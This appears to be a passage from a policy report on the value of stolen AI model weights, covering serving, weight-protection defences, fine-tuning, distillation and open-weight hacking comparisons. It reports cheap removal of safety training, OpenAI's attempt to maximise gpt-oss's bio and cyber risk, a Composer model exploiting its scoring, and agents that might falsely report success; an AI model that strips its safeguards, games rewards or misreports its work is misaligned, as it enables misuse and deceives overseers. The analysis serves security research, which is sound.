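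With a fivefold difference in output per chip, a skilled team could get as much from 4,000 chips as a less skilled team would get from 20,000. For a thief with thousands of chips, that makes up for some of the chips that export controls withhold. For a gang with two servers and a handful of users, the gain is smaller and may not be worth months of work.

Some of the best techniques are now in software that anyone can download. vLLM reports 2,200 tokens a second per H200 for DeepSeek's model and lets operators switch on expert parallelism with a single setting. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) explained how to run Kimi K2 on 128 H200s about ten days after Moonshot released the model in July 2025. K2's design closely follows DeepSeek's, so most of the earlier work carried over. A stolen model with a similar design could also reuse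 that work, but one with a new kind of layer would need new code before any of these tools could run it.

### Moving the model to different chips

Developers write their serving code for the chips they use. Code that Anthropic wrote for Google's or Amazon's chips would not run on an H200, so a thief would have to rewrite at least the parts that control the hardware. This obstacle may grow as developers design their own chips. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* describes how the company develops its models, serving software, memory and network together with its own chip, Jalapeño. An engineer can convert the weights for another chip, but a model designed around one machine may run less efficiently on another.

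Huawei has shown that a strong team can move a model to very different hardware. DeepSeek deployed its R1 model on Nvidia chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers from Huawei and the Chinese cloud company SiliconFlow ran R1 on a machine that links 384 of Huawei's Ascend chips. They wrote new versions of the main calculations, spread the model's experts so that each half of a chip held one, and quantised the model to 8 bits. Each chip produced 1,943 tokens a second, with delays of under 50 milliseconds between a user's tokens. When the team cut the delay to under 15 milliseconds, each chip's output fell to 538 tokens a second because it could handle fewer conversations at once.

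In Huawei's tests, the quantised model was about as accurate as DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks. This is good evidence that careful quantisation need not make a model much less accurate, though Huawei was testing its own product. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports a later improvement to 2,400 tokens a second per chip.

The next table compares these results with others for the same DeepSeek models. The H20 figure is from LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), which describes work at the Chinese company Ant Group. The figure for the newer GB200 is from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025).

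| Chip | Output tokens per second per chip | Prompt length | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 710 | 4,096 tokens | September 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend | 1,943 | About 4,000 tokens | June 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend, later result | 2,400 | | August 2025 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2,800 | 2,000 tokens | May 2025 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 13,386 | 2,000 tokens | September 2025 |

Huawei's chips reached 70 to 85 per cent of the H100 result, but the comparison is rough because prompt lengths and permitted delays differed. The figures also overstate the output of a whole installation, because in most of these systems other machines processed the prompts. Zuo and colleagues claim better efficiency than the H100, but they measure it relative to each chip's rated arithmetic speed.

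The H20 result qualifies the earlier calculation in which H20s generated text as fast as H200s with 200 conversations on eight chips. A skilled team can run many more conversations at once, which removes much of the memory bottleneck and probably makes arithmetic, where the H20 is weak, the limit. Controls on arithmetic speed therefore matter more when the thief has better engineers.

Huawei's achievement would be hard for most actors to repeat. The paper has 46 authors, including people who designed the hardware, and the machine took years to develop. But a Chinese state laboratory with a stolen model wouldn't have to repeat it, because it could call on the same engineers. Together, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Ant Group and Huawei have already solved most of the known problems of serving large models on both Nvidia and Chinese chips. Iran and North Korea have no public record of comparable work.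 They could run the free software on smuggled Nvidia chips, and would probably get correct output at a fraction of the speed, as the early user of Kimi K3 on sixteen H200s did.

### The software around the model

Agent tools, which decide what to keep in the model's prompt, can lower quality even when the model is running correctly. In March and April 2026 Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that led to six weeks of complaints, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The weights hadn't changed, and customers who used the model directly saw no difference.

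A thief without the developer's agent tools could use one of the many free alternatives. The stolen model would probably adapt to unfamiliar tools fairly well, since developers sell access to customers who build their own. It might still do worse on long tasks than in published tests, because developers often run those tests with tools they have adjusted to the model. A thief who only wants answers to questions needs almost no agent tools.

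### Whether AI agents can do the work

Most of these tasks are programming, and AI agents now do much of the programming at AI companies. A thief could give an agent the weights, the documentation of a free serving program and the error messages, and tell it to get the model running. If that worked reliably, a lack of serving skill would no longer stop the thief.

The best figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching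 training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent at writing code for inference and serving.

A thief could get more from an agent than a 25 per cent success rate suggests. The estimate counts only tasks completed without human help, which a thief could supply. The agent can also try again. If attempts were independent, four attempts would have a 68 per cent chance of producing at least one success, though in practice an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. Repeated attempts are most useful when the thief can recognise a good result. Speed is easy to measure, but the faults that degraded Claude were hard to detect, and an agent that introduced one might report success. OpenAI's researchers still complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

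OpenAI's tasks also differ from a thief's. Its engineers were probably asking agents to improve a system that specialists had already made very fast, which is harder than getting a conventional model to run on free software. But the agents could use working internal code and some of the best AI models in the world. A thief who had only the weights of an unfamiliar design would be giving agents a different task, and these figures provide little evidence of how well they would do it. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so even the rise since March may not come entirely from better models.

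For now, AI agents probably help most when thieves already have a few competent engineers, who can divide up the work and notice when an answer is wrong. A small team with agents might do what a larger team did in 2025. People with no experience of serving models could likely get a conventional model running, but would struggle to make it fast or to confirm that its outputs were as good as the original's.

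### Making copied weights harder to run

Developers can deliberately add to these difficulties, for example by tying the weights to particular hardware. The developer stores the weights only in encrypted form, and approved chips receive the key once they prove that they are running approved software. A copied file is useless without the key. Confidential computing, which Nvidia's recent accelerators support, provides much of what this requires by running the model in a protected environment that even the data centre's owner can't access.

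*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that confidential computing controls access to an accelerator's memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because the chip has to read them for every token. Someone with direct access to the hardware might still recover them. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that confidential computing slows inference by roughly 10 to 20 per cent. Every machine that handles the weights also has to support it, and it can currently protect at most a 72-chip rack as a unit. That is enough to serve a model as large as Kimi K3, but big services link many racks.

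A secure weight module would go further. This specialised, tamper-resistant device would hold the weights and never release them in usable form, but it remains mostly a proposal. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research what AI security most needs. Confidential computing came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof weight module eighth. The paper describes the module as not yet designed or built.

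Jain and colleagues tested a less demanding defence, CloakLM, which scatters the weights across an accelerator's memory in a random order and gives only the serving software the information needed to find them. Serving software normally stores a model in long, orderly stretches, so someone who captures the raw memory from outside can work out which bytes belong together. CloakLM cut the share of the layout in continuous stretches from over 90 per cent to under 3 per cent.

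Jain and colleagues rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model from captured memory in about eight hours without the CloakLM defence, but could not rebuild even 64 MB in the same time with it. CloakLM moves memory in blocks of 2 MB, so 64 MB is 32 blocks, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders. The defence did not measurably slow ordinary inference, and each reshuffle took a few seconds at most. It also fills the connection to the accelerator with meaningless traffic while the model loads, which raised the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

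The tests used models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, on L40S chips. Eight hours is also short for a state prepared to work for years, and a cleverer method might not need to try so many orders. Jain and colleagues aim only to make attacks harder, and they expect attackers to adapt.

More fundamentally, CloakLM offers no protection once an intruder controls the machine that serves the model, because that machine can locate all the weights. It also does not help if someone copies the ordinary weights file from storage, where the arrays are in order and usually named. The hardware-bound methods can protect stored weights, but only if no unencrypted copy exists elsewhere, including on the machines used for training or research experiments. A thief who finds an unencrypted copy only has to do the ordinary work of serving the model.

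## Fine-tuning and further training of a stolen model

A stolen model that runs correctly still behaves as its developer trained it to. It refuses some requests, has no information about the thief's documents or machines, and falls further behind newer models every month. A thief can change any of this with more training, which may take an afternoon with a few hundred examples or months with trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning trains the model on examples of the behaviour the thief wants. Reinforcement learning scores the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Further training resumes the developer's main training process on a large body of new text.

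### What each kind of training costs

Training the example model takes 360 billion operations per token, under the earlier rule of six operations per active parameter. An H200 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed processes about 1,100 tokens a second, so training on a trillion tokens would cost roughly $760,000 at $3 per chip-hour. Reinforcement learning costs about three times as much per token because the model must first generate the attempts it learns from, at only about 500 tokens a second per chip.

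| Adaptation of the example model | Computing on H200s | Data | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tune, 10 million tokens | 3 chip-hours, under $10 | Hundreds or thousands of examples | One competent person |
| Reinforcement learning, 100 billion tokens | 81,000 chip-hours, $240,000 | Thousands of tasks that software can mark | A small specialist team |
| Reinforcement learning, 1 trillion tokens | 810,000 chip-hours, $2.4 million | Many more such tasks, with machines to run them on | A larger specialist team |
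| Further training, 1 trillion tokens | 250,000 chip-hours, $760,000 | About 750 billion words of clean, well-chosen text | Dozens of people |
| Further training, 5 trillion tokens | 1.3 million chip-hours, $3.8 million | Five times as much text | Dozens of people |

The data and staff columns are rough judgements based on published projects. The computing column covers a single successful run and leaves out earlier failed runs and small experiments. It understates actual computing use by the largest proportion for the small fine-tune, because loading the model, testing it and trying again take much more chip time than the training.

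Small fine-tunes differ from the other kinds of training more in memory than in cost. A common kind of small fine-tune keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra numbers alongside them, which takes only somewhat more memory than running the model. Training all 2 trillion parameters takes 4 terabytes for the weights at 16 bits, another 4 for the pending adjustments to them, and 16 for the optimizer's running averages. Those 24 terabytes would fill about 170 H200s, with no room left for intermediate results. A gang with two servers could therefore do a small fine-tune but would struggle to do anything larger. For a state, 170 chips is a modest number, well below the 760 or so that trigger the American rule on overseas rental, and they could train the model on a trillion tokens in about two months.

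### Removing the safeguards

A model's refusals are among the cheapest things to change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and a thief with a copied file is in the same position as someone who downloaded an open model. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Yong and colleagues did the same to a much larger model, Kimi K2.5, in April 2026. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that an expert needed about ten hours and less than $500 to cut that model's refusals on a standard set of harmful requests from 100 to 5 per cent. The altered model kept nearly all its abilities.

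Kimi K2.5 has about fifteen times as many parameters as the Llama model, but removing the safeguards cost at most a few hundred dollars in both cases. One reason is that Kimi uses only 32 billion parameters for each token, while the Llama model uses all 70 billion. The example model uses 60 billion per token, so its size alone would not make its safeguards expensive to remove. These costs do not include the expert's pay or training.

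Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training, which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes as promising but not yet robust. Some methods meant to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge turned out to have only hidden it, and other researchers have broken the best current methods with very little extra training. For now, a developer whose weights have been stolen should assume that anyone who can run the model can also stop it from refusing requests.

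### How much danger OpenAI could add to gpt-oss

Removing a model's refusals does not give it new abilities. It is harder to find out whether a well-funded team could also train dangerous new abilities into it. The best public evidence comes from OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, the company tried to make the larger one, with about 120 billion parameters, as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity.

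OpenAI's staff imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good software for reinforcement learning, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on a finished one. A capable thief would be in a similar position, except that OpenAI's staff used the training system that had produced the company's own reasoning models.

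The team first trained a version that almost never refused requests and did about as well as the original on general tests. For biology, they then trained the model to answer specialist questions using a web browser, with questions from public and internal sets. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking-contest challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately flawed program. They compared the results with those of other open-weight models and o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

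| Field | Change after training | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | One point better on one test, worse on three | Generally the best, often by little |
| Biology, four outside tests | | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with browsing |
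| Professional hacking contests | Slight gain, within the margin of error | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks | None: no successes without hints | The same | Not compared |

The biology model still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, despite extra training in that skill. In cybersecurity, the team also tried training the model on a stronger model's successful solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps. No method added more than four percentage points. The team estimated from the model's results that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching for software flaws on their own machines could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts against someone else's network would probably attract attention.

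Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and to browsing. These mattered less in hacking, where the original model never refused the tasks and browsing rarely helped. Most of its failures in hacking came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too soon on a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively on the skills involved. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High capability in either field.

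OpenAI had an interest in this result because it wanted to release the model. The study's stated limitations also suggest that a determined team could do better. The training sets were small, the cybersecurity set contained no newly discovered flaws in real software, and the tools around the model were simple. The researchers tried no further training on text. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets by about half before the original training. The one relevant comparison suggests that restoring this material would not have helped much, because o4-mini, a closed model trained without the reduction, did no better on the biology tests. The comparison with other open-weight models is also uneven, since none of them received the same extra training.

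Tests this thorough are rare. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. They found that only one family met all four of the evaluation standards they propose, and that most met none.

The gpt-oss result suggests that a thief would gain more dangerous capabilities by stealing a stronger model than by spending a few million dollars on specialist training. The thief's version of gpt-oss would have been roughly as capable as o3, which was far behind the frontier models of late 2026. A frontier model with its refusals removed would be well ahead of anything OpenAI's team produced, even before specialist training. But the study tested a modest amount of training on one model that had little left to gain from it, and other projects have had much larger gains from more training.

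### What gets in the way of further training

A thief who wants those larger gains may have the wrong version of the model. Serving customers requires only the post-trained model, so the machines that do this may not hold the base model. Training the post-trained model on raw text makes it more like a base model, which can weaken skills it learned in post-training, such as following instructions, using tools and reasoning at length. The thief would then have to redo much of the post-training without the developer's examples, tasks or scoring methods.

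The file may also be a quantised copy. A 4-bit parameter can take only 16 values, and most training adjustments are far smaller than the gap between neighbouring values. A thief can convert the parameters back to a 16-bit format and train from there, but this doesn't restore the lost precision. Training would start from a somewhat worse model, though perhaps only slightly worse if the developer quantised it well.

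Losing the optimizer state matters little, but the thief still has to choose a learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it to near zero by the end of training. At that rate the model learns very little, but raising it makes the model worse for a while before it improves. The thief needs trial runs to find a good value.

Further training of a stolen model is harder without the developer's data and training environments. A thief can download a great deal of text but won't know which sources the developer favoured, how it filtered them or in what order it used them. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are simulated workplaces where the model can act and software can score the result. For a programming task, an environment is a complete copy of a software project with its tools, its tests and a fault to fix. The *Composer 2 Technical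 Report* (2026) from Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, describes a system that can run hundreds of thousands of these environments at once in each cluster of machines and start more than 500 a second. Cursor had already built the underlying platform for its own product.

Mixture-of-experts models add another difficulty. Tiny rounding differences between the software that generates the attempts and the software that trains on them can make the router choose different experts for the same token. The training software then calculates the wrong probabilities for the model's output, which adds noise to every adjustment. Cursor solved this by recording which experts the model used during generation and, with some exceptions, making the training software use the same ones. Cursor published this solution, so a thief could copy it, but they would still have to build it into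 software for the stolen model's design.

A stolen model can help with some of its own further training. Cursor's *Composer* describes how the company used earlier versions of its model to set up and check new training environments automatically. A frontier model could do the same for a thief, and could also write practice tasks and mark the answers. The thief would still need people who could recognise a bad task, because models become good at exploiting flaws in the scoring. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the company's model recovered deleted code from a leftover temporary file instead of rewriting it as intended.

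### Forgetting, and how to limit it

Further training changes the weights to improve the model's results on the new data, but does nothing to preserve abilities that the data doesn't exercise. A model trained for long enough on Russian military documents would get better at handling them but might get worse at mathematics. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. It is a particular danger for a thief who lacks the developer's tests and may not notice which abilities have declined.

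The simplest way to keep a model from losing old abilities during further training is replay, which mixes text like the original training data into the new data. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues tested this in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024). With some replay and a careful learning rate schedule, their models did about as well as models trained from scratch on the old and new data together. The largest model had 10 billion parameters, and the researchers had the original data. A thief doesn't have that data, but can have the stolen model answer a wide range of questions before training starts and mix the answers into the new data. This preserves only the abilities that the thief thinks to ask about.

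Another method penalises the new model for moving too far from the old one. Reinforcement learning often uses a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for this:

KL(new, old) = average of log(new probability ÷ old probability), over text that the new model writes

If the new model gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the old one gave it 0.4, that token adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the total. A token with the same probability under both models adds nothing. Training subtracts a multiple of this total from the model's score, so the model's behaviour changes only where the change raises the reward by more than the penalty. Cursor used a KL penalty when training Composer 2. The method needs exact probabilities from both models, which anyone who has the weights can calculate.

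A thief can also leave the original weights fixed and train only a small set of extra numbers, or average the weights from before and after training. Both methods reduce forgetting but usually limit how much the model can learn. Forgetting may not matter to a thief with a narrow purpose. A group that wants a model for finding software flaws, for example, loses little if the model gets worse at poetry.

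### Composer, a legal example

Cursor's Composer models show what a capable firm can do with weights it did not create. Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and released it in March 2026. Cursor did not steal the weights, which Moonshot publishes. After reports about the model's origin, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor had used the weights through Fireworks AI in an "authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

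According to Cursor's technical report, the company compared Kimi K2.5 with other open-weight models, including ones from DeepSeek and the Chinese company Zhipu, on their knowledge of programming and on how well they kept track of many changes to a file and predicted Cursor's own code. It then trained Kimi further on a large dataset, mostly code. Most of this training used passages of 32,000 tokens, and a shorter stage used passages of 256,000 tokens so that the model could handle long tasks. After a short fine-tune on programming tasks, Cursor began large-scale reinforcement learning in environments that imitated real sessions with its product.

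Before relying on this sequence, Cursor tested it on a smaller model from the Qwen family. It trained three copies on different amounts of code and put each through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards afterwards. This suggests that a thief would improve a stolen model more by doing both further training and reinforcement learning than by doing only the cheaper of the two.

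The next table gives scores from the report. CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, and the other two tests are public.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Cursor raised the model's programming ability from far behind the closed models of the time to about their level. The gain was largest on Cursor's own test, which resembles the tasks the model was trained on. Moonshot, using its own agent tools, reports a score of 73.0 for the original model on SWE-bench Multilingual, almost the same as Composer 2's, so some of the apparent gain on that test may come from differences in tools. The scores all measure programming and don't show what other abilities the model lost.

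These results seem to conflict with the gpt-oss study, in which extra reinforcement learning barely improved hacking. Scale explains some of the difference. OpenAI's team had 264 hacking challenges, while Cursor had a large supply of realistic tasks and also trained the model on more code first. The share of problems that Composer solved at least once in several attempts rose along with its average score, which is evidence against some researchers' view that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at problems it could already solve occasionally. A state that invested as much in cyber attack tasks as Cursor did in programming might therefore get much more out of a stolen model than OpenAI's team got out of gpt-oss.

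Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026, trained from the same Kimi checkpoint but with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Its score rose from 61.7 to 69.3 on Terminal-Bench and from 52.2 to 63.2 on a harder version of CursorBench. Cursor says that its own training and reinforcement learning used 85 per cent of the computing in Composer 2.5, which leaves 15 per cent for Moonshot's work.

Cursor's share of the computing would have cost roughly $35 million at $3 per H200-hour. Moonshot trained the original Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026). With 32 billion active parameters, that takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If this was at most 15 per cent of the total, Cursor's share was at least 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 12 million H200-hours. The cost estimate could be off by a factor of a few, because Cursor used newer chips that do more work per dollar and does not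 say exactly how it measures computing. The estimate is still about nine times the cost of the largest run in the earlier table, for a model with about half as many active parameters.

Starting from finished weights therefore saved Cursor perhaps a seventh of the computing in the final model. The total saving was larger, because the 15 per cent probably leaves out Moonshot's failed experiments, and Cursor did not have to wait while someone designed and trained a base model. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, staff from Cursor and Fireworks gave speed as a reason for starting from an open model. But the more a thief plans to improve a stolen model, the less the theft contributes to the final result.

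Cursor also had advantages that a thief would lack. The report on Composer 2 names 54 contributors. Fireworks generated the attempts for reinforcement learning on machines in the United States and Europe. Cursor's customers constantly supplied real work, and the company has used their reactions to improve the model several times a day. A thief who has to keep the model secret can't learn from thousands of customers, though an intelligence agency could learn in a similar way from its own staff.

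By the time Cursor released Composer 2.5, it was already moving away from Kimi. It was working with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to train a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total computing. In July SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor's help (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, which gave Cursor access to what it calls the world's largest fleet of GPUs (Cursor, 2026). Someone else's weights were most useful to Cursor while it had the skill to improve a model but too few chips to train a large one from scratch.

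### Distilling a stolen model into another

Chinese developers have built on foreign weights too. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned two of Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning problems answered by its much larger R1 model. The Llama models learned to reason at length in R1's style without reinforcement learning of their own. Other people then altered DeepSeek's versions. Wallace and colleagues cite an "uncensored" edition of the smaller one among their examples of models whose refusals have been removed.

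DeepSeek used its own model as the teacher and other developers' models as the students. A thief would more likely do the reverse and use the stolen model to teach one of their own. The student can be small enough to run cheaply and can use a design that the thief's serving software already supports, which avoids much of the work of running an unfamiliar frontier model at scale. It also contains none of the stolen weights, so its origin may be harder to prove.

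Companies can distil a model without stealing it, by collecting its answers through the developer's interface, and American developers have accused Chinese companies of doing so on a large scale, as CNAS (2026) notes. Holding the weights makes distillation more efficient, mainly because the thief can see every probability the model calculates. Suppose the teacher reads "The two sides signed the treaty in" and gives Paris a probability of 50 per cent, Geneva 30 and Vienna 20. Someone using the interface sees one answer, perhaps "Paris", and would have to ask many times to discover the rest. Someone with the weights gets all three figures at once and can train the student to match them:

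loss for one token = sum over the vocabulary of teacher's probability × log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

The loss is zero when the two models agree exactly. A student trained only on the teacher's text gets a much noisier training signal, because it learns to make only the one observed token more likely.

The teacher can also correct the student's own writing. After the student attempts a problem, the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token the student chose. A large difference between the teacher's probability and the student's shows where the student went wrong, whereas a score for the whole attempt shows only that it failed somewhere. Cursor used a version of this for Composer 2.5, in which the model served as its own teacher. When the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, Cursor added a short reminder of the available tools at that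 point in the text. Cursor then trained the model to produce the same probabilities without the reminder as it had with the reminder.

A thief with the weights can also see the model's full reasoning, which many developers hide or summarise for customers. The thief can ask any number of questions without rate limits or monitoring, and can remove the model's refusals first so that a student model trained on its outputs doesn't learn them.

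The cost is also lower. At 500 tokens a second per H200, the example model could write a trillion tokens of training text for about $1.7 million, compared with $5 million at the price RAND gave for buying output. Calculating probabilities for existing text is far cheaper, because the model can process a whole passage at once. At the 65 per cent efficiency that Epoch AI found for such work, the example model could process a trillion tokens this way for about $155,000.

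Comparing probabilities token by token is simple only if the stolen model and the thief's own model divide text into the same tokens, and they probably use different tokenizers. Storing every probability for a trillion tokens of text would also take 400 petabytes, assuming a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and two bytes per probability. The thief would therefore have to store only the probabilities of the most likely tokens or run the two models side by side during training.

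A student model trained on a stolen model's output can pick up habits that the thief never sees. Dang, Xie and Younis trained a teacher agent with a strong tendency to delete files, then trained a student on the teacher's work on safe, unrelated tasks, with every mention of deletion removed. Nexairi Mentis reports that in their main test the student's deletion rate was 100 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a student without such a teacher. The case was deliberately extreme, but a thief can't assume that filtering the text will remove an unwanted trait of the stolen model, including one the developer put there on purpose.

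Distillation mostly brings a student model closer to its teacher's performance and seldom takes it far beyond. A thief who wants to surpass the stolen model needs the methods that made it good.

### Why weights do not show how to build the next model

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call those methods algorithmic insights, defined as techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. They divide these insights into those about the main training, post-training and running the finished model. Outsiders can infer some of them from a model's behaviour or speed, but others, such as a subtle training trick, are nearly invisible from outside.

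The weights reveal the design of the network, and a thief who had both a post-trained model and its base could compare them to see which parts changed. The weights reveal much less about how the developer trained the model. Cursor published some details of Composer 2's training that companies often keep secret. Its engineers found that a faster but less exact way of dividing numbers ruined training after about a hundred steps of reinforcement learning in one number format, yet did no harm in another. They left out a common adjustment to the scores because it exaggerated trivial differences between equally correct attempts. When the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in its code comments, they could add a reward to discourage it. A thief who copied only the finished weights would benefit from all these decisions, but when training their own model would still have to discover,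 for example, that the faster division can ruin training.

Some insights are worth more than any one model because they can improve every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that made language models much better at doing what users ask. Someone who stole the method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. Weights are more useful to a group that wants to use a model next month, while a laboratory with its own training programme might learn more from the developer's code and records.

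Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also write that the holder of a weights file can extract value from it "without making any additional research and development investment". This is true of running the model or removing its refusals, but Composer shows that keeping a model competitive takes substantial further investment. By their figures, developers use about five times as much computing for their largest models each year, and better algorithms bring the annual increase in effective computing to about fifteenfold. A thief can't match any of this growth without supplying the research and the chips.

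Using a model is becoming harder to distinguish from building its successor, as models such as those behind OpenAI's agents do more of the research themselves. A thief who copied such a model could use it to run experiments and rediscover some of the methods that were not stolen with it. They would still lack the developer's records of what had already failed, and each experiment would need chips that the thief could otherwise use for inference or training.

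## What the thief could have had without stealing

Anyone with the hardware to run a stolen frontier model can also run an open-weight one, and many thieves could pay for access to a closed one. The gain over these alternatives, one of the three factors in the value of a theft, therefore varies widely with the task and the thief.

A company that steals a model it could have paid to use gains almost nothing on ordinary work, because paid access would give it the same answers. It does gain privacy and perhaps saves money. Paid access is much less useful to a thief whose requests the developer would refuse or report, so such a thief has to compare the stolen model with open-weight models instead.

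For some work, open-weight models are already as good as the models a thief might steal. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it said the model was competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5, which Fortune (2026) described as perhaps the most powerful model then on public sale. In blind tests, developers preferred K3 to Fable 5 for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A thief who copied Fable 5 that month to build websites would have gained nothing once Moonshot published K3's weights.

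Paid access can also disappear. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, to US citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. A foreign company that relied on Fable 5 would have gained almost nothing from a stolen copy before the suspension, but afterwards it would have gained the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model it could get.

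### How open-weight models compare at hacking

The most detailed public comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. It covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu).

The institute gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Eighteen would suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, while eight would normally take a specialist with at least ten years in the field. The models had five attempts at each task. They also attacked simulated computer networks, including The Last Ones, a network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had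 ten attempts at this, with up to 100 million tokens for each.

| Open-weight model | Comparable closed models on short tasks | Comparable closed model on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is 7 months older |

The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the gap has narrowed. The alternatives are also cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

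The open-weight models did worse on the long simulation than on the short tasks, but AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks had no defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably slightly underestimated them.

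AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had made in April. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too powerful for general release. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 typically stalled around step 11. A thief who stole that version of Mythos might have taken over a whole network of this kind in 60 of every 100 attempts, instead of few or none with GLM-5.2.

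The same theft would have been worth much less to someone who only wanted to find flaws in code. In tests of that skill by the security company Semgrep, GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability to be significantly below that of the strongest closed American models. Both findings can be true because finding a flaw is only one part of an attack.

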